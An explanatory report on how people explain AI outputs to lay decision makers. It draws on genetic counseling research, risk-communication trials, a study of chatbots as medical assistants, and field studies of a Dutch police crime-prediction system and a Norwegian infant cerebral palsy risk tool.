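# Human explainers of AI outputs: lessons from genetic counseling and medical risk communication

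## Human explainers and the example of genetic counseling

A human explainer of AI outputs conveys what a model has produced to someone who must then make a decision or live with one. Doctors, nurses, caseworkers and analysts do this work, mostly as a small part of another job. Genetic counselors have done comparable work since the late 1940s, explaining uncertain test results to people who know little genetics and may have to act on them. Their experience, together with experiments on how patients understand risk, is probably the best available guide to explaining AI outputs to lay people.

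A 57-year-old man whose transplanted kidney has been getting weaker has an appointment at a transplant clinic. He is invented, but the tool his doctor uses is real. It plots a model's estimate of the risk that the kidney will fail within a year, and over several months the line has climbed from a yellow area into a red one. If the kidney fails, he can go on dialysis, try for a second transplant or choose palliative care, and it helps to have thought about these options before the emergency. The doctor turns the screen toward him, and he asks whether red means that he is going to lose the kidney.

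*Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction in kidney transplant care* (Osmanodja, Spencker and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this tool at the Charité hospital in Berlin. The model uses about 300 inputs and was trained on the records of more than 1,500 transplant recipients. Doctors see each score alongside five factors that raised or lowered it. They could show the score to patients, and their training advised them to consider doing so when it was high. Over twelve months, 14 of 36 patients whose doctors had the tool recalled a conversation about what would happen if they lost the kidney, compared with 16 of 40 whose doctors did not have it. The trial was smaller than planned, so it could have missed a modest effect. But low use is a more likely reason for the null result, since one doctor reported using the score at every visit and the others reported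 using it at 30% of visits or fewer. The trial therefore provides little evidence about how well doctors explain such a score, though it suggests that a score can be in a patient's record for months without anyone explaining it.

### Who explains what to whom

In the scene, the doctor is the *explainer*. The patient is the *lay decision maker*, someone who makes a decision based on a model's output without training in the model or its statistics. For both of them, the tool is an *opaque model*, one whose users cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Menon, Abba Omar and colleagues point out in *Lessons from Clinical Communications for Explainable AI* that simple models, such as a short series of if-then rules, are easy to read, while the complex ones in wide use are inscrutable even to their developers. Software can approximate the reasons behind a complex model's prediction, as it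 does with the five factors on the Berlin screen. So the doctor knows far more medicine than the patient but may know only slightly more about why the line is red.

The role also exists outside clinics. In a criminal court, a probation officer may give a judge a risk score, and a defense lawyer may then have to explain it to the defendant. In child welfare, a caseworker may receive a score about a family and have to explain it to the parents. Researchers who studied the Dutch police observed analysts turning crime forecasts into advice for officers on patrol. The transplant patient both makes the choice and lives with it, but in court the judge decides and the defendant lives with the result, so an explanation that helps one of them may be of little use to the other.

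It is not settled who should explain AI outputs to patients. In *A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives* (2026), all three groups thought that patients would need help interpreting the outputs, and suggested that the treating clinician might be the best person to give it. They added that clinicians may need training and set-aside time. Some patients wanted to read the output alone first, because an appointment leaves little room to think. Prainsack, Buyx and Fiske (2018), in *Data-driven Medicine Needs a New Profession*, consider it unfair and unfeasible to give the job to doctors who are already overworked. They propose a "health information counselor", a specialist who sees patients on a doctor's referral and has training in statistics, data quality, communication and privacy law. The counselor would sometimes advise against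 collecting more data. No trial has tested this proposal, but the role closely resembles that of a genetic counselor.

### How genetic counseling arose

The American geneticist Sheldon Reed coined the term "genetic counseling" in 1947. Kreuz (2021), in *Genetic counseling*, quotes his later description of it as "a kind of social work without eugenic connotations". Eugenics, the movement to improve a population's heredity by controlling who had children, put society's interests first, whereas Reed wanted a service that put the family first. Sarah Lawrence College in New York opened the first master's program in 1969, and *Prospects and challenges for the genetic counsellor profession in the German-speaking countries* dates Europe's first, at Manchester, to 1992. *The global status of genetic counselors in 2023* reports more than 10,250 genetic counselors in nearly 50 countries by the end of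 2022, including over 6,500 in the United States.

Early genetic counselors mostly conveyed facts. Veach, Bartels and LeRoy (2007) recount in *Coming Full Circle* that Joan Marks, who shaped the Sarah Lawrence program in its first years, noticed counselors giving out medical information and avoiding emotion, on the assumption that people would then decide rationally. Marks added counseling classes and drew on the psychologist Carl Rogers, whose client-centered therapy relies on empathy and lets the client set the direction. Official definitions of genetic counseling also came to cover more than facts. In 1975 a committee of the American Society of Human Genetics listed five things that counseling should help a family do. The first three are to understand the medical facts, the part heredity plays and the available options. The other two are to choose a course that fits the family's own goals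 and standards, and to adjust to the disorder or the risk. The current American definition shortens this to helping people "understand and adapt".

The stress on the family's own choice also had a political purpose. As *Disability, Genetic Counseling, and Medical Education* explains, respect for autonomy let counselors separate their part in reproductive decisions from the state control that eugenics had meant. From this came the ideal of *nondirectiveness*, which *Attitudes Towards Non-directiveness Among Medical Geneticists in Germany and Switzerland* describes as supporting patients in reaching their own decisions instead of guiding them to an outcome that the counselor or the service has chosen beforehand. (How far counselors manage this in practice is another matter.)

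### What happens before and after a test

Much of a genetic counselor's work comes before any test result. The National Cancer Institute's *Cancer Genetics Risk Assessment and Counseling (PDQ®)*, a reference summary for American health professionals, describes a first session that begins with the *counselee*, the person receiving counseling. The counselor asks why they have come, what they believe causes cancer, whom they have watched go through it, and how they cope with bad news. The counselor then draws a three-generation family tree, judges whether a test makes sense, and explains what it could and could not reveal.

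Drawing a family tree can reveal a more important question than the one the patient asked. Kreuz describes a pregnant woman who asked whether the contraceptive pills she had been taking could harm the embryo. While drawing her family tree, the counselor found several male relatives with intellectual disability, in a pattern that suggested fragile X syndrome, an inherited condition. A genetic test confirmed it. A counselor who had accurately answered only the question about the pills would have missed the condition.

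German guidelines are stricter still about tests that predict a future illness in a healthy person. Before the test, the counselor must discuss how often it gives false positives and false negatives, and how informative a positive result is. The person being counseled can withdraw and has a right not to know. Kreuz and the German association for families with Huntington's disease (an inherited and fatal brain disorder) want at least four weeks between the first contact and taking the sample, so that people can reconsider and settle practical matters such as insurance.

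After the test, the counselor explains the result, what it means for the counselee's health and for relatives, and what to do next, then arranges referrals and follow-up. People who receive good news may need this support as much as those who receive bad news. Kreuz recalls a young woman who felt sure she had inherited her mother's Huntington's disease. She had taken over her mother's role in the household and held back from pursuing a career or a relationship. When the test came back negative, she had great trouble reorganizing her life.

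### The reciprocal engagement model

These sessions rest on a set of beliefs about the people taking part. In November 2005, Veach and colleagues brought together 23 directors or their representatives from 20 of the 30 accredited genetic counseling programs in North America and asked them to describe practice as it was rather than as it ought to be. The discussions led to the *reciprocal engagement model*, which has five tenets.

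| Tenet | The belief behind it | What the counselor tries to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic information is key | It is better to be informed than uninformed, and people come because they want information | Select what is relevant to this person, present it so that they can follow it, and open new perspectives |
| Relationship is integral to genetic counseling | Results are only as good as the connection between counselor and patient | Build trust and good communication in both directions |
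| Patient autonomy must be supported | Patients know best, within their own family and culture | Agree on goals at the start, work through the decision together, and leave the patient more in control |
| Patients are resilient | Most people can cope with hard news if they have adequate information and support | Help patients recognize and use their own strengths |
| Patient emotions make a difference | Feelings affect what people want to know, what they take in and what they choose | Find the worries behind the feelings and protect the patient's self-esteem |

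Only one of the model's five tenets is about information, so explaining, in this model, involves more than transferring facts. The model has a thin base, though, because it records the beliefs of the profession's teachers, who ran out of time before they could say much about what a counselor should do at each point in a session. Some of the research that Veach and colleagues review also suggests that practice differs from the model. Recordings of 167 sessions that three counselors held before a breast cancer gene test showed mainly biomedical teaching. Researchers still use the model as a framework, for instance in *In their own words* (2026), a study of how patients experience their sessions.

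### Why the comparison with AI is plausible

Genetic results resemble AI outputs in several ways that make them hard to explain. They are usually probabilities, since a person who carries a harmful variant may never fall ill. They rest on technical work that the person being counseled cannot check. Some cannot yet be interpreted. The standard example is a variant of uncertain significance, whose effect on disease risk is not yet known. Genetic results can also lead to irreversible choices, such as surgery to remove healthy breasts or ovaries, or ending a pregnancy.

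Genetic counselors already explain the outputs of statistical models. The National Cancer Institute describes several that estimate a person's chance of carrying a harmful variant or of developing cancer, along with their limitations. The Gail model, which estimates the risk of breast cancer over a period such as five years, ignores cancers on the father's side of the family. Many such models rely on data from mostly white populations and may fit other people poorly. If a woman's mother had breast cancer at 65 and a biopsy has found abnormal cells in the woman's own breast, a risk estimate based only on her mother's illness will be too low, because the biopsy finding matters more. The counselor has to notice this and set the estimate aside, which is very nearly the job of someone who explains an AI risk score.

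Both kinds of explainer also have to relate group statistics to one person. In *Breaking bad news in the era of artificial intelligence and algorithmic medicine*, Post, Badea and colleagues (2022) ask how a patient should interpret a prediction that a model has derived from many other people's data. Their example is a one-year survival rate of 50%, which means that about half of the people with this diagnosis were still alive after a year. It doesn't show which half the patient will be in. Similarly, when the transplant patient asks whether red means that he will lose his kidney, the explainer cannot tell him from the score.

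The comparison has limits. Menon and colleagues, who draw lessons from how doctors obtain consent to treatment, note that such conversations depend on a relationship between two people. These conversations are therefore better suited to explaining a single prediction than to explaining how a whole system works. Genetic counseling is also voluntary, whereas a defendant or a parent under investigation has not asked for a score. The analogy is strongest for a patient with a choice to make and weaker outside medicine.

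### The statistical terms an explainer needs

The Berlin tool can illustrate all of them. *Sensitivity* is the share the tool flags among patients whose kidneys will fail, and *specificity* is the share it leaves unflagged among patients whose kidneys will last. Both are calculated from groups of patients whose outcomes are known. A flagged patient doesn't yet know his outcome, so he needs the *positive predictive value*, which is the share of flagged patients who lose the kidney.

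These numbers can differ widely because the last one depends heavily on the *base rate*, the share of the tested group that has the condition. When a condition is rare, nearly everyone tested is free of it, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms. A tool can then catch almost every true case and still be wrong about most of the people it flags.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the event happens. If a model gives a large number of patients a risk of 30%, and about 30 in every 100 of them lose the kidney, it is well calibrated at that level. Calibration is a property of groups, and a model that gave every patient the base rate would be well calibrated overall but wouldn't help anyone choose. A model can also be poorly calibrated in a new population. Post and colleagues warn that a model developed on one group of patients may not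 suit people elsewhere with different backgrounds or illnesses.

The remaining two terms describe people. *Overtrust* is relying on a model more than its accuracy in the case at hand warrants. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion over one's own correct judgment or other evidence, and is one way overtrust arises. People also make the opposite error of trusting a model too little. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* (2026) reports a randomized study in which participants assessed videos of Barrett's esophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can precede cancer. They disregarded correct AI advice in 16% of cases, and after seeing the AI's advice they changed 9% of their initially correct assessments to wrong ones. Urging participants to trust the AI more, or less, in every case would have made one of these errors worse.

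### Understanding, reassurance and calibrated trust

An explanation can succeed in three different ways, and studies often measure one but draw conclusions about another. *Understanding* means that people know what they can and cannot conclude from the output, and could explain this in their own words. *Reassurance* means that they feel calmer or better cared for. *Calibrated trust* means that they rely on the model more when it is more likely to be right.

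Any of these can occur without the others. The young woman with the negative Huntington's test got a clear answer, but it did not bring her peace. People also commonly feel at ease without understanding. In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026), one patient who was at ease and had no wish to understand the AI compared the doctor to a plumber, whose tools a customer does not ask about. Whether such ease is warranted depends on the doctor and the tool, and feeling at ease is not evidence about either.

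Trust is the hardest of the three to measure because what people report and what they do can differ. Participants in the survey *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions* (2026) had less trust in clinicians who used AI for predictions, yet said they were just as likely to follow the recommended course. The survey did not record whether they would actually do so. Trust ratings also cannot show whether trust is calibrated. To test that, researchers need to include cases where the model is right and cases where it is wrong, then check whether people rely on it more when it is right.

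The Berlin trial shows how easily a study can overlook whether patients understand their risk. Osmanodja and colleagues asked patients about their distress, their relationship with the doctor and their part in decisions. These were sensible questions for a trial about conversations, but a patient could have given the best possible answer to each while believing that red meant the kidney was certain to fail.

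## Deciding whether a person should explain the output

Clinics and public offices have little time for trained people to explain outputs in conversation, and a clear letter may be enough for some outputs. Genetic counseling is the best place to look for evidence on which ones, because researchers have measured what counseling changes and have also run trials without it.

### What genetic counseling achieves

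People who have counseling before a cancer gene test know more afterwards and worry less. Culver, Bertsch and colleagues (2024) drew this conclusion in *Systematic evidence review and meta-analysis of outcomes associated with cancer genetic counseling* from the 25 studies, out of 5,393 articles, that met their criteria. Counseling also lowered people's estimates of their own risk, which are often too high. It had no significant effect on anxiety, depression, satisfaction or *decisional conflict* (feeling unsure about a choice). The reviewers rated the certainty of this evidence as low or very low. They found no eligible studies of counseling after a test, the part of genetic counseling most like explaining an AI output.

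The National Society of Genetic Counselors (NSGC), the profession's US organization, had planned to base a practice guideline on this review. Its working group decided there was too little good evidence to write one, as Levin, Salo‐Mullen and colleagues (2025) report in *Call to action for genetic counseling research in hereditary cancer*.

When researchers can measure the benefit, it is usually small. *The efficacy of genetic counseling for familial colorectal cancer* (Ciucă, Clancy and colleagues, 2025) combined 30 studies of 2,782 people who had inherited or familial bowel cancer or were at risk of it. It reported each effect as *Cohen's d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

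| Outcome or group | Effect of counseling (d) |
|---|---|
| Knowledge, perceived risk and other beliefs | 0.30 |
| Anxiety, worry and other feelings | 0.16 |
| Attending cancer screening | 0.54 |
| Quality of life | 0.06 (not significant) |
| People with a negative test result | 0.52 |
| People with a positive test result | 0.23 |
| People with an uncertain or uninformative result | 0.06 (not significant) |
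| Teams that included a genetic counselor | 0.30 |
| Teams without one | 0.16 |

A d of 0.30 means that the average person after counseling does better than about 62% of people did before it. This may overstate the benefit, since 29 of the 30 studies compared people before and after counseling without a control group, and some people would have read up on the subject or calmed down anyway. The figure for uninformative results comes from only four studies, too few to rule out a small benefit. It is still a warning for AI, because people who get a middling risk score are in much the same position as people who get an uninformative test result.

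The same team's randomized trial in Romania did have a control group. In *The efficacy of genetic counselling for familial colorectal cancer*, Ciucă, Clancy and colleagues (2025) gave half their participants one counseling session of 60 to 80 minutes in addition to usual care. Sixty-two people returned the final questionnaire. The counseling group scored higher on *empowerment*, the belief that one can make informed choices and cope (d = 0.71), and did somewhat better on anxiety, depression and knowledge. Their estimates of their own risk did not change significantly. The trial is better evidence of reassurance than of understanding, because it measured knowledge by asking people to mark how much they thought they knew on a line from 0 to 100. Follow-up lasted only weeks, and the paper's first author ran every counseling session.

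It is harder to get people to come away with the right number. Watson, Lloyd and colleagues (1999), in *The impact of genetic counselling on risk perception and mental health*, followed 282 women with a family history of breast cancer at four London clinics. The share who gave their own lifetime risk correctly rose from 9% before counseling to 31% immediately afterwards, then fell to 17% a year later. Of the 126 women who initially overestimated their risk and answered again after a year, 77 still overestimated it. The marking was strict, since any figure other than the geneticist's counted as wrong. Accuracy was higher from the start in another study, *Communication and information-giving in high-risk breast cancer consultations*, where the share of women without cancer who estimated their risk accurately rose from 50% to 70%.

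People's estimates of their own risk can also improve a great deal after counseling and still be badly wrong. *Risk perception after genetic counseling in patients with increased risk of cancer* (Rantala, Platten and colleagues, 2009) reports on people at a Stockholm clinic whose risk turned out to be no higher than the general population's 5% to 11%. On average, they estimated their risk at 69% before counseling and 39% a week afterwards.

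The evidence on worry is mixed but more encouraging. Watson and colleagues found no change in distress about cancer. But *Changes in psychological distress after cancer genetic counselling* reports that women worried less after counseling, whatever risk they were told they had. Most of the drop came straight after the session, which suggests that counseling caused it. *The use of telephone in genetic counseling versus in-person counseling* reports a similar drop that lasted a year among people without cancer. The drop was about the same in person and by telephone, so an explainer may not need to be in the room.

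### Trials that left the counselor out

If counseling brings modest gains, requiring it could do more harm than good by putting people off the test. Elizabeth Swisher, a cancer specialist who led the largest trial of this question, gives the example of HIV testing in the 1980s, when people had to have counseling first and come back for the result. She recalls in UW Medicine's *Skipping counseling doesn't raise cancer gene test distress* that only highly educated white men ended up getting tested.

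Swisher's MAGENTA trial offered American women a home test for 19 genes linked to ovarian and breast cancer. *MAGENTA (Making Genetic testing accessible)* (Rayes, Bowen and colleagues, 2019) describes the design. Every woman watched a five-minute video. The researchers then randomly assigned each woman to telephone counseling both before and after the test, only before it, only after it, or neither. In all four groups, a woman could ask for a counselor at any time, and anyone with a harmful variant had to speak to one, so the trial removed compulsory counseling mainly for women with less serious results.

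MAGENTA was a *noninferiority* trial, which tests whether a new approach is worse than the old one by more than a margin the researchers chose in advance, whereas an ordinary trial tests whether it is better. A noninferior approach may therefore still be slightly worse. MAGENTA's margin was 4 points on the Impact of Event Scale, a questionnaire about distressing thoughts. The researchers assumed at the start that less counseling would raise distress by more than 4 points, and would drop that assumption only if the data strongly contradicted it.

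*An alternative model for genetic testing delivery proposed*, a summary from the European Society for Medical Oncology, gives results for 3,839 women. In the main group, women with a personal or family history of cancer, all three reduced forms of counseling were noninferior to full counseling for distress three months after the result. Anxiety, depression and regret did not differ significantly. More women completed testing in the two arms without counseling before the test.

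This is good evidence that most such women can skip counseling without serious distress, but the trial's 4-point margin was fairly wide. Rayes and colleagues expected a standard deviation of 15.3, which makes 4 points a d of about 0.26. The average effect of counseling on feelings in the bowel cancer meta-analysis was 0.16. The comparison is rough because the people and questionnaires differed, but it suggests that women could lose a benefit of that size and the result would still fall within the trial's margin.

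Low distress also doesn't show that women understood their results, since a woman who takes a negative result as proof that she will never get cancer will probably feel fine. Rayes and colleagues planned to measure genetics knowledge as well, but the noninferiority claim was about distress. Most participants were white and college educated, and all of them had internet access and a health professional to share the result with. People who find written material hard to follow might have done worse.

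Chatbots have done about as well as standard care at getting people to take genetic tests. *Uptake of Cancer Genetic Services for Chatbot vs Standard-of-Care Delivery Models* reports the BRIDGE trial of 3,073 primary care patients whose family history made them eligible for a cancer gene evaluation. Uptake of testing was equivalent, meaning any difference was small enough to disregard by the trial's own standard, although significantly more patients in standard care ordered a test. Few chatbot users asked to see a counselor. The researchers took this as a sign that people accepted the chatbot, but people who have misunderstood something may see no reason to ask.

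Nearly all of this concerns the stage before the test result. *Metrics Used for the Evaluation of Chatbots Providing Cancer Genetic Risk Assessment* reviews 14 chatbot studies, only one of which involved a chatbot that also gave education after the test. *Patient decision support resources inform decisions about cancer susceptibility genetic testing* (Kohut, Morton and colleagues, 2023) reviews 27 resources such as booklets and websites. Some of the resources for people considering a test were meant to replace a counselor, but all of those for people with a harmful variant were meant to supplement counseling. *An eHealth Delivery Alternative for Cancer Genetic Testing for Hereditary Predisposition* describes a trial in patients with metastatic cancer that does replace the counselor after the test for some participants.

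One study, *Impact of a digital platform on genetic counselling encounters* (Mighton, Jan and colleagues, 2026), did measure knowledge. It included 167 Australian families who were given access to a website about optional genetic screening. Their children had been seriously ill in hospital and had already had one genetic test. Before counseling, parents who used the site answered an average of 6.4 of 9 questions correctly, compared with 4.2 for those who didn't. After counseling, the averages were 6.2 and 4.9, and neither change was significant.

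These results are weak evidence that the website taught parents and the counselors did not. Parents chose whether to use the site, and those who did may have been keener to learn. Between 24% and 44% of parents answered each survey, and only ten non-users answered the questions before counseling, so the surveys could easily have missed a real gain among non-users. When every parent in a session had used the site, the discussion of screening took about 20 minutes instead of 25, but the sessions were no shorter overall. About half of each session covered other matters, such as the child's health, and a knowledge quiz would not measure any benefit from that.

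Patients say they want a person. NSGC (2025) publicized a survey in which 358 of 383 people who had seen a genetic counselor said that an AI chatbot could not have given them the same information. But the respondents had all chosen or been sent to a counselor and were mostly imagining what a chatbot would have told them, and genetic counselors have an interest in the result. The patients' preference is a reason to keep a person available, but it is weak evidence about how well a chatbot would explain.

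### When people consult a model on their own

Chatbots built on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, can produce an answer and explain it in the same conversation. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether this makes a human explainer unnecessary. Each of the 1,298 UK participants read descriptions of everyday medical problems, chose a level of care from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions that might be responsible. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a health website.

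| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used an accurate model were no better at judging the level of care needed than people without one, and they were worse at naming conditions.

Information was lost in both directions between the participants and the models. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with an incomplete description of the symptoms. Relevant conditions mentioned in the conversations were also often missing from participants' final answers. A relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of conversations, but in only about half as many final answers. The models typically suggested about two conditions, of which about a third were right, and participants were not very good at picking out the right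 ones. Small changes in wording could matter too. Two people described a brain hemorrhage in very similar terms, but one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

A good explainer handles the steps that went wrong here, such as asking about missing symptoms and working out which suggestion fits. But no participant had a human helper, so we cannot tell from the trial how much one would have added. Two studies cited by Bean and colleagues give some reason to doubt that a helper would have added much. In one, doctors with a language model were only marginally better at diagnosis than doctors without one. In the other, AI did not help radiologists read chest X-rays. In both, the AI alone did better than the professionals using it, which suggests that putting a person between the model and the patient can also lose information.

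The data are also old. Bean and colleagues collected them between August and October 2024, and newer models have since replaced all three they tested. Better models may ask better questions, though the researchers caution that higher test scores might not help real users. Participants also judged written cases rather than their own symptoms. A fixed output, such as the kidney risk score in the Berlin trial, doesn't depend on how well a patient describes symptoms to a chatbot. People's trouble applying the answer to the case in front of them seems more likely to carry over to fixed outputs.

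### Dividing the work between AI and the clinician

One compromise is for AI to help with the explaining while the clinician remains responsible for what the result means. *In the Middle, Not on Top* (Gong, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for places where a doctor may see 40 to 80 patients a day for five to seven minutes each. Its messaging system, CLEAR, lets patients go over a doctor's instructions in simpler words after a visit and draft follow-up questions. The doctor gets a short summary of what is still unclear and responds.

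Patients in their studies said they felt safer asking the AI questions that seemed too basic for a doctor. This could help an explainer, who can only correct misunderstandings they know about. But the main study involved 20 patients and 8 providers, and the benefits were self-reported. The researchers also noticed that the AI's consistent tone could make a provisional judgment sound final, and that a doctor might treat its summary as the full record when it had left out the patient's doubts. It seems sensible to let doctors see the patient's own words next to the summary.

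### Which outputs need a person

The trials in genetics mostly reserve counselors for results that call for action. In *BRCA-DIRECT digital pathway for diagnostic germline genetic testing*, a British trial with breast cancer patients, the researchers assigned 97.5% of participants to get their results online, but invited anyone with a positive result to book a telephone consultation instead. A similar rule could work for AI outputs, though nobody has tested one.

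| Situation | How to explain it | Support from genetics |
|---|---|---|
| General information before there is an output | In writing, by video or by chatbot | Several trials, mostly of distress or uptake |
| An output that calls for no change, from a model that suits the person | In writing or automatically, with a number to call | MAGENTA, for distress |
| An output that could lead to a serious or irreversible step | In conversation with a person | Usual practice, with little testing of the alternative |
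| An output that is uncertain or conflicts with other facts, when a decision depends on it | In conversation with a person | Weak and mixed |
| Any output, if someone asks for help or can't follow the written version | In conversation with a person | Counseling was available on request to everyone in MAGENTA |

Having a person explain the output is partly a precaution, and a reasonable one when the next step may be surgery. MAGENTA and BRCA-DIRECT did not test what happens when people with a positive result get no counselor, so these studies cannot show that talking with a counselor protects them.

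Whether a person should explain the output is most debatable when the output is uncertain. In the model of care that ESMO describes, patients receive results showing variants of uncertain significance electronically, as they do negative results, and can ask for a counselor. That may be fine when nothing depends on the answer, but it would be risky when the output is uncertain because the model lacks an important fact. The woman whose risk estimate left out her abnormal biopsy would have received a reassuring letter, and nobody would have noticed the mistake. Someone has to check that the model suits the person before sending a low score, even if no conversation follows. The letter should also make clear what a low score does not rule out.

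A gene test usually makes it fairly clear who has a positive result, but with a risk score someone has to choose a threshold, which determines how many conversations are needed. Suppose a hospital scores 1,000 people a month and each conversation takes 25 minutes, about as long as the Australian counselors spent on screening when some parents hadn't used the website. Talking to everyone would take about 417 hours a month, while talking only to the 100 people with the highest scores would take about 42. If one in twenty of the others asked for a call, that would add about 19 hours. Lowering the threshold to flag 200 people would raise the 42 hours to about 83, and if the condition is rare, most of the extra conversations would be about false alarms.

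Even 42 hours is a lot for doctors with six minutes per patient, since each conversation would take about four appointments. Trained nurses or counselors could hold some of the conversations by telephone. The hospital also has to schedule them, because they may not happen if left to a doctor's discretion, as the low use of the score in the Berlin trial suggests. A hospital should find out whether it can staff the conversations its threshold requires before it gives patients any scores.

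## Learning what the model's output means before explaining it

Staff who have time for these conversations also need to know what the output means, but often nobody has told them. The fullest account of what explainers do when they haven't been told comes from policing.

### Police analysts and the crime map

The Dutch police's Crime Anticipation System (CAS) divided the country into squares of 125 by 125 meters. It estimated a week ahead where and when burglaries, car thefts and other common crimes were most likely, and colored those squares on a map. Police managers were supposed to use the map to plan patrols but never really looked at it. They left that to *intelligence officers*, back-office staff who until then had mostly looked things up in police databases.

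Waardenburg (2021), in *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence*, describes 31 months of fieldwork among these officers at a station in a large city, with 565 hours of observation and 33 interviews. The study also appeared as a journal article, *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*. The evaluators of a trial run wanted the officers to explain why the model predicted a crime, but the data scientists thought the officers could give those explanations without knowing how the model worked. One data scientist said, "they just get the maps".

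At first the officers acted as what Waardenburg calls *messengers*. Each week they clicked through 168 menu entries and copied every predicted time and place into a document for the managers. They left nothing out because any prediction might come true. They also assumed the managers knew what lay behind the predictions. The managers didn't, and they found the lists too long to use.

The officers then tried to become *interpreters*, which meant finding out why a square had turned red, because the reason affected the advice. One officer said that a patrol might help if a prediction came from past crimes in the area, but if it came from signs of wealth, it would be better to get residents to improve their locks. The officers asked for a tool that would show the reasons behind each prediction, and one said that even the top three would help. They got a list of all the variables in the model,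 which didn't show which ones had mattered for a given square.

The data scientists told the officers that the mathematics probably went beyond human reasoning. This is surprising, because CAS used logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. *Closing the Gaps on Inscrutability* (Rinta-Kahila, Asadi Someh and colleagues, 2025) lists linear regression, a close relative, among the methods whose logic people can trace. Waardenburg reports that the amount of data and the number of predictions made CAS opaque in practice, even to the data scientists. Still, the model had only 47 predictive inputs, and a programmer could probably have printed the three that added most to each square's score. That would have answered the officers' question, though it would not have shown why burglars chose a particular street. Explainers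 who are told that nobody can explain a model should ask whether anyone has tried to.

On their own, the officers searched the police databases for reasons behind the predictions and found what looked like real faults. When people come home to a burgled house, the report often gives a range of possible times, such as 8:00 to 18:00. The officers worked out that CAS probably used the start of the range, which would explain why it predicted so many burglaries in the morning. The data scientists replied that theirs was the only scientifically proven method. When an officer pointed out that CAS was predicting car burglaries where cars were not allowed, the lead developer insisted that the place was a parking area. The officers and data scientists worked in different buildings and met about twice a year.

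The officers had more success with the police side of the job. They printed out predictions, discussed them with other officers who knew the streets, and learned that managers wanted something short and concrete. They cut the list from about 28 time slots to five and about 56 places to two, and deleted burglary predictions if there had been no burglaries the week before. They also added details of their own, such as a nearby center for ex-convicts or the names of possible suspects. The managers liked the result and gave them 20 minutes at the start of management meetings.

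Each of these changes made the advice easier to use but moved it further from what the model had estimated. A model that draws on three years of data may be right to flag a street even after one quiet week. *Hotspots and blind spots* (Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2018) describes two intelligence officers choosing between two places that CAS flagged regularly and two that it had never flagged before. They picked the new ones because the police might get bored with the others, although a place that CAS flags every week may well be flagged for a good reason.

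By the end, the officers were *curators*, who chose the advice themselves. They had their own spreadsheet tool, which summarized past crimes in a way they could follow. They looked at CAS, if at all, only to see whether it supported a judgment they had already made. Their advice to managers fitted on one slide, without sources. The head of the intelligence department told them to keep their choice of tools from the managers, who never noticed that the officers no longer relied on the model.

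### Why the advice still looked objective

The police came to trust CAS more even as the intelligence officers who advised them were losing faith in it. Waardenburg and colleagues found that police officers came to rank the advice above their own judgment and that of colleagues who knew the neighborhood. One described local officers as subjective, with their own agendas. Police officers had heard how many variables CAS used, and some concluded that they weren't clever enough to question it. They also couldn't tell which parts of the advice came from the model, because it was all presented on the same clean slide.

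At a briefing in June 2018, the slide paired a prediction of public nuisance with a suspect whom an intelligence officer had found in the databases and added by hand. Several police officers objected that the man was a much tougher criminal and that watching him for nuisance was ridiculous. The commander overruled them, reasoning that there was bound to be a reasonable link because the information came from the intelligence department.

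CAS had played no part in choosing that man. The Dutch justice minister, van Weel (2026), assured parliament in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het artikel ‘Politie stapte in stilte af van algoritme’* that the system's results referred to areas and never to people. This was true of the model's results, but the slides did refer to people.

The intelligence officers may have given better advice than the model would have. Waardenburg studied how they worked, not whether crimes happened where they expected, so the study can't settle this. But the managers could not judge it either, because they didn't know whose advice they were following. Burglaries at the station fell by 47% in a year, and the managers gave much of the credit to the algorithm at a time when the officers were already deleting and rewriting its predictions. (Waardenburg mentions that burglars may simply have moved into cybercrime.)

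The police phased CAS out from December 2025, according to *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*, its entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register. Van Weel told parliament that CAS had helped several teams but that its exact operational value was unclear. If other stations also mixed the model's predictions with their own, that may be part of the reason, because no one can tell whether a model helped without a record of which advice came from it.

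Explainers can disagree with a model, and sometimes should, but they should make clear what is the model's output and what is their own opinion. An intelligence officer could have told the managers that CAS ranked one street highest, but that the officer would send the patrol elsewhere because a burglar who had been active on that street was now in custody.

### Clinicians who could check the evidence

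Clinicians at a Norwegian hospital were in a better position, because they could examine the evidence the model used. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) reports an 18-month study of the development of a tool that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy, a movement disorder caused by early brain damage. The tool needs only a three-minute video of the infant moving. Three clinicians tried it on nine infants, and saw each score only after they had decided what care the child needed.

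The developers expected the clinicians to want technical explanations. When the developers asked, the clinicians couldn't describe what they wanted, so the team showed them only the scores and waited for questions. The first infant's score was 1%, which matched the clinicians' opinion, and they barely reacted. The second infant also scored 1%, but the clinicians were slightly worried about this child. One of them, called Hanne in the study, asked whether she could see what the model had seen in the video.

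The developers also watched the clinicians settle a disagreement. One saw signs of cerebral palsy and two did not, so she replayed a ten-second clip until the others saw them too. This gave the team the idea for a graph showing the estimated risk for each five seconds of video, so that clinicians could replay the parts with high estimates. The third infant had a score of 8%, mostly because of the last half minute. Hanne and a colleague replayed it and noticed a clenched fist, which can be a sign of cerebral palsy but is usually a coincidence without other signs.

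The eighth infant's score was 76%, but the clinicians had judged the risk to be low. Hanne first thought she had missed something. She watched the video again and did another assessment of the infant's movements, and the child did not do very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but they decided to watch the child more closely.

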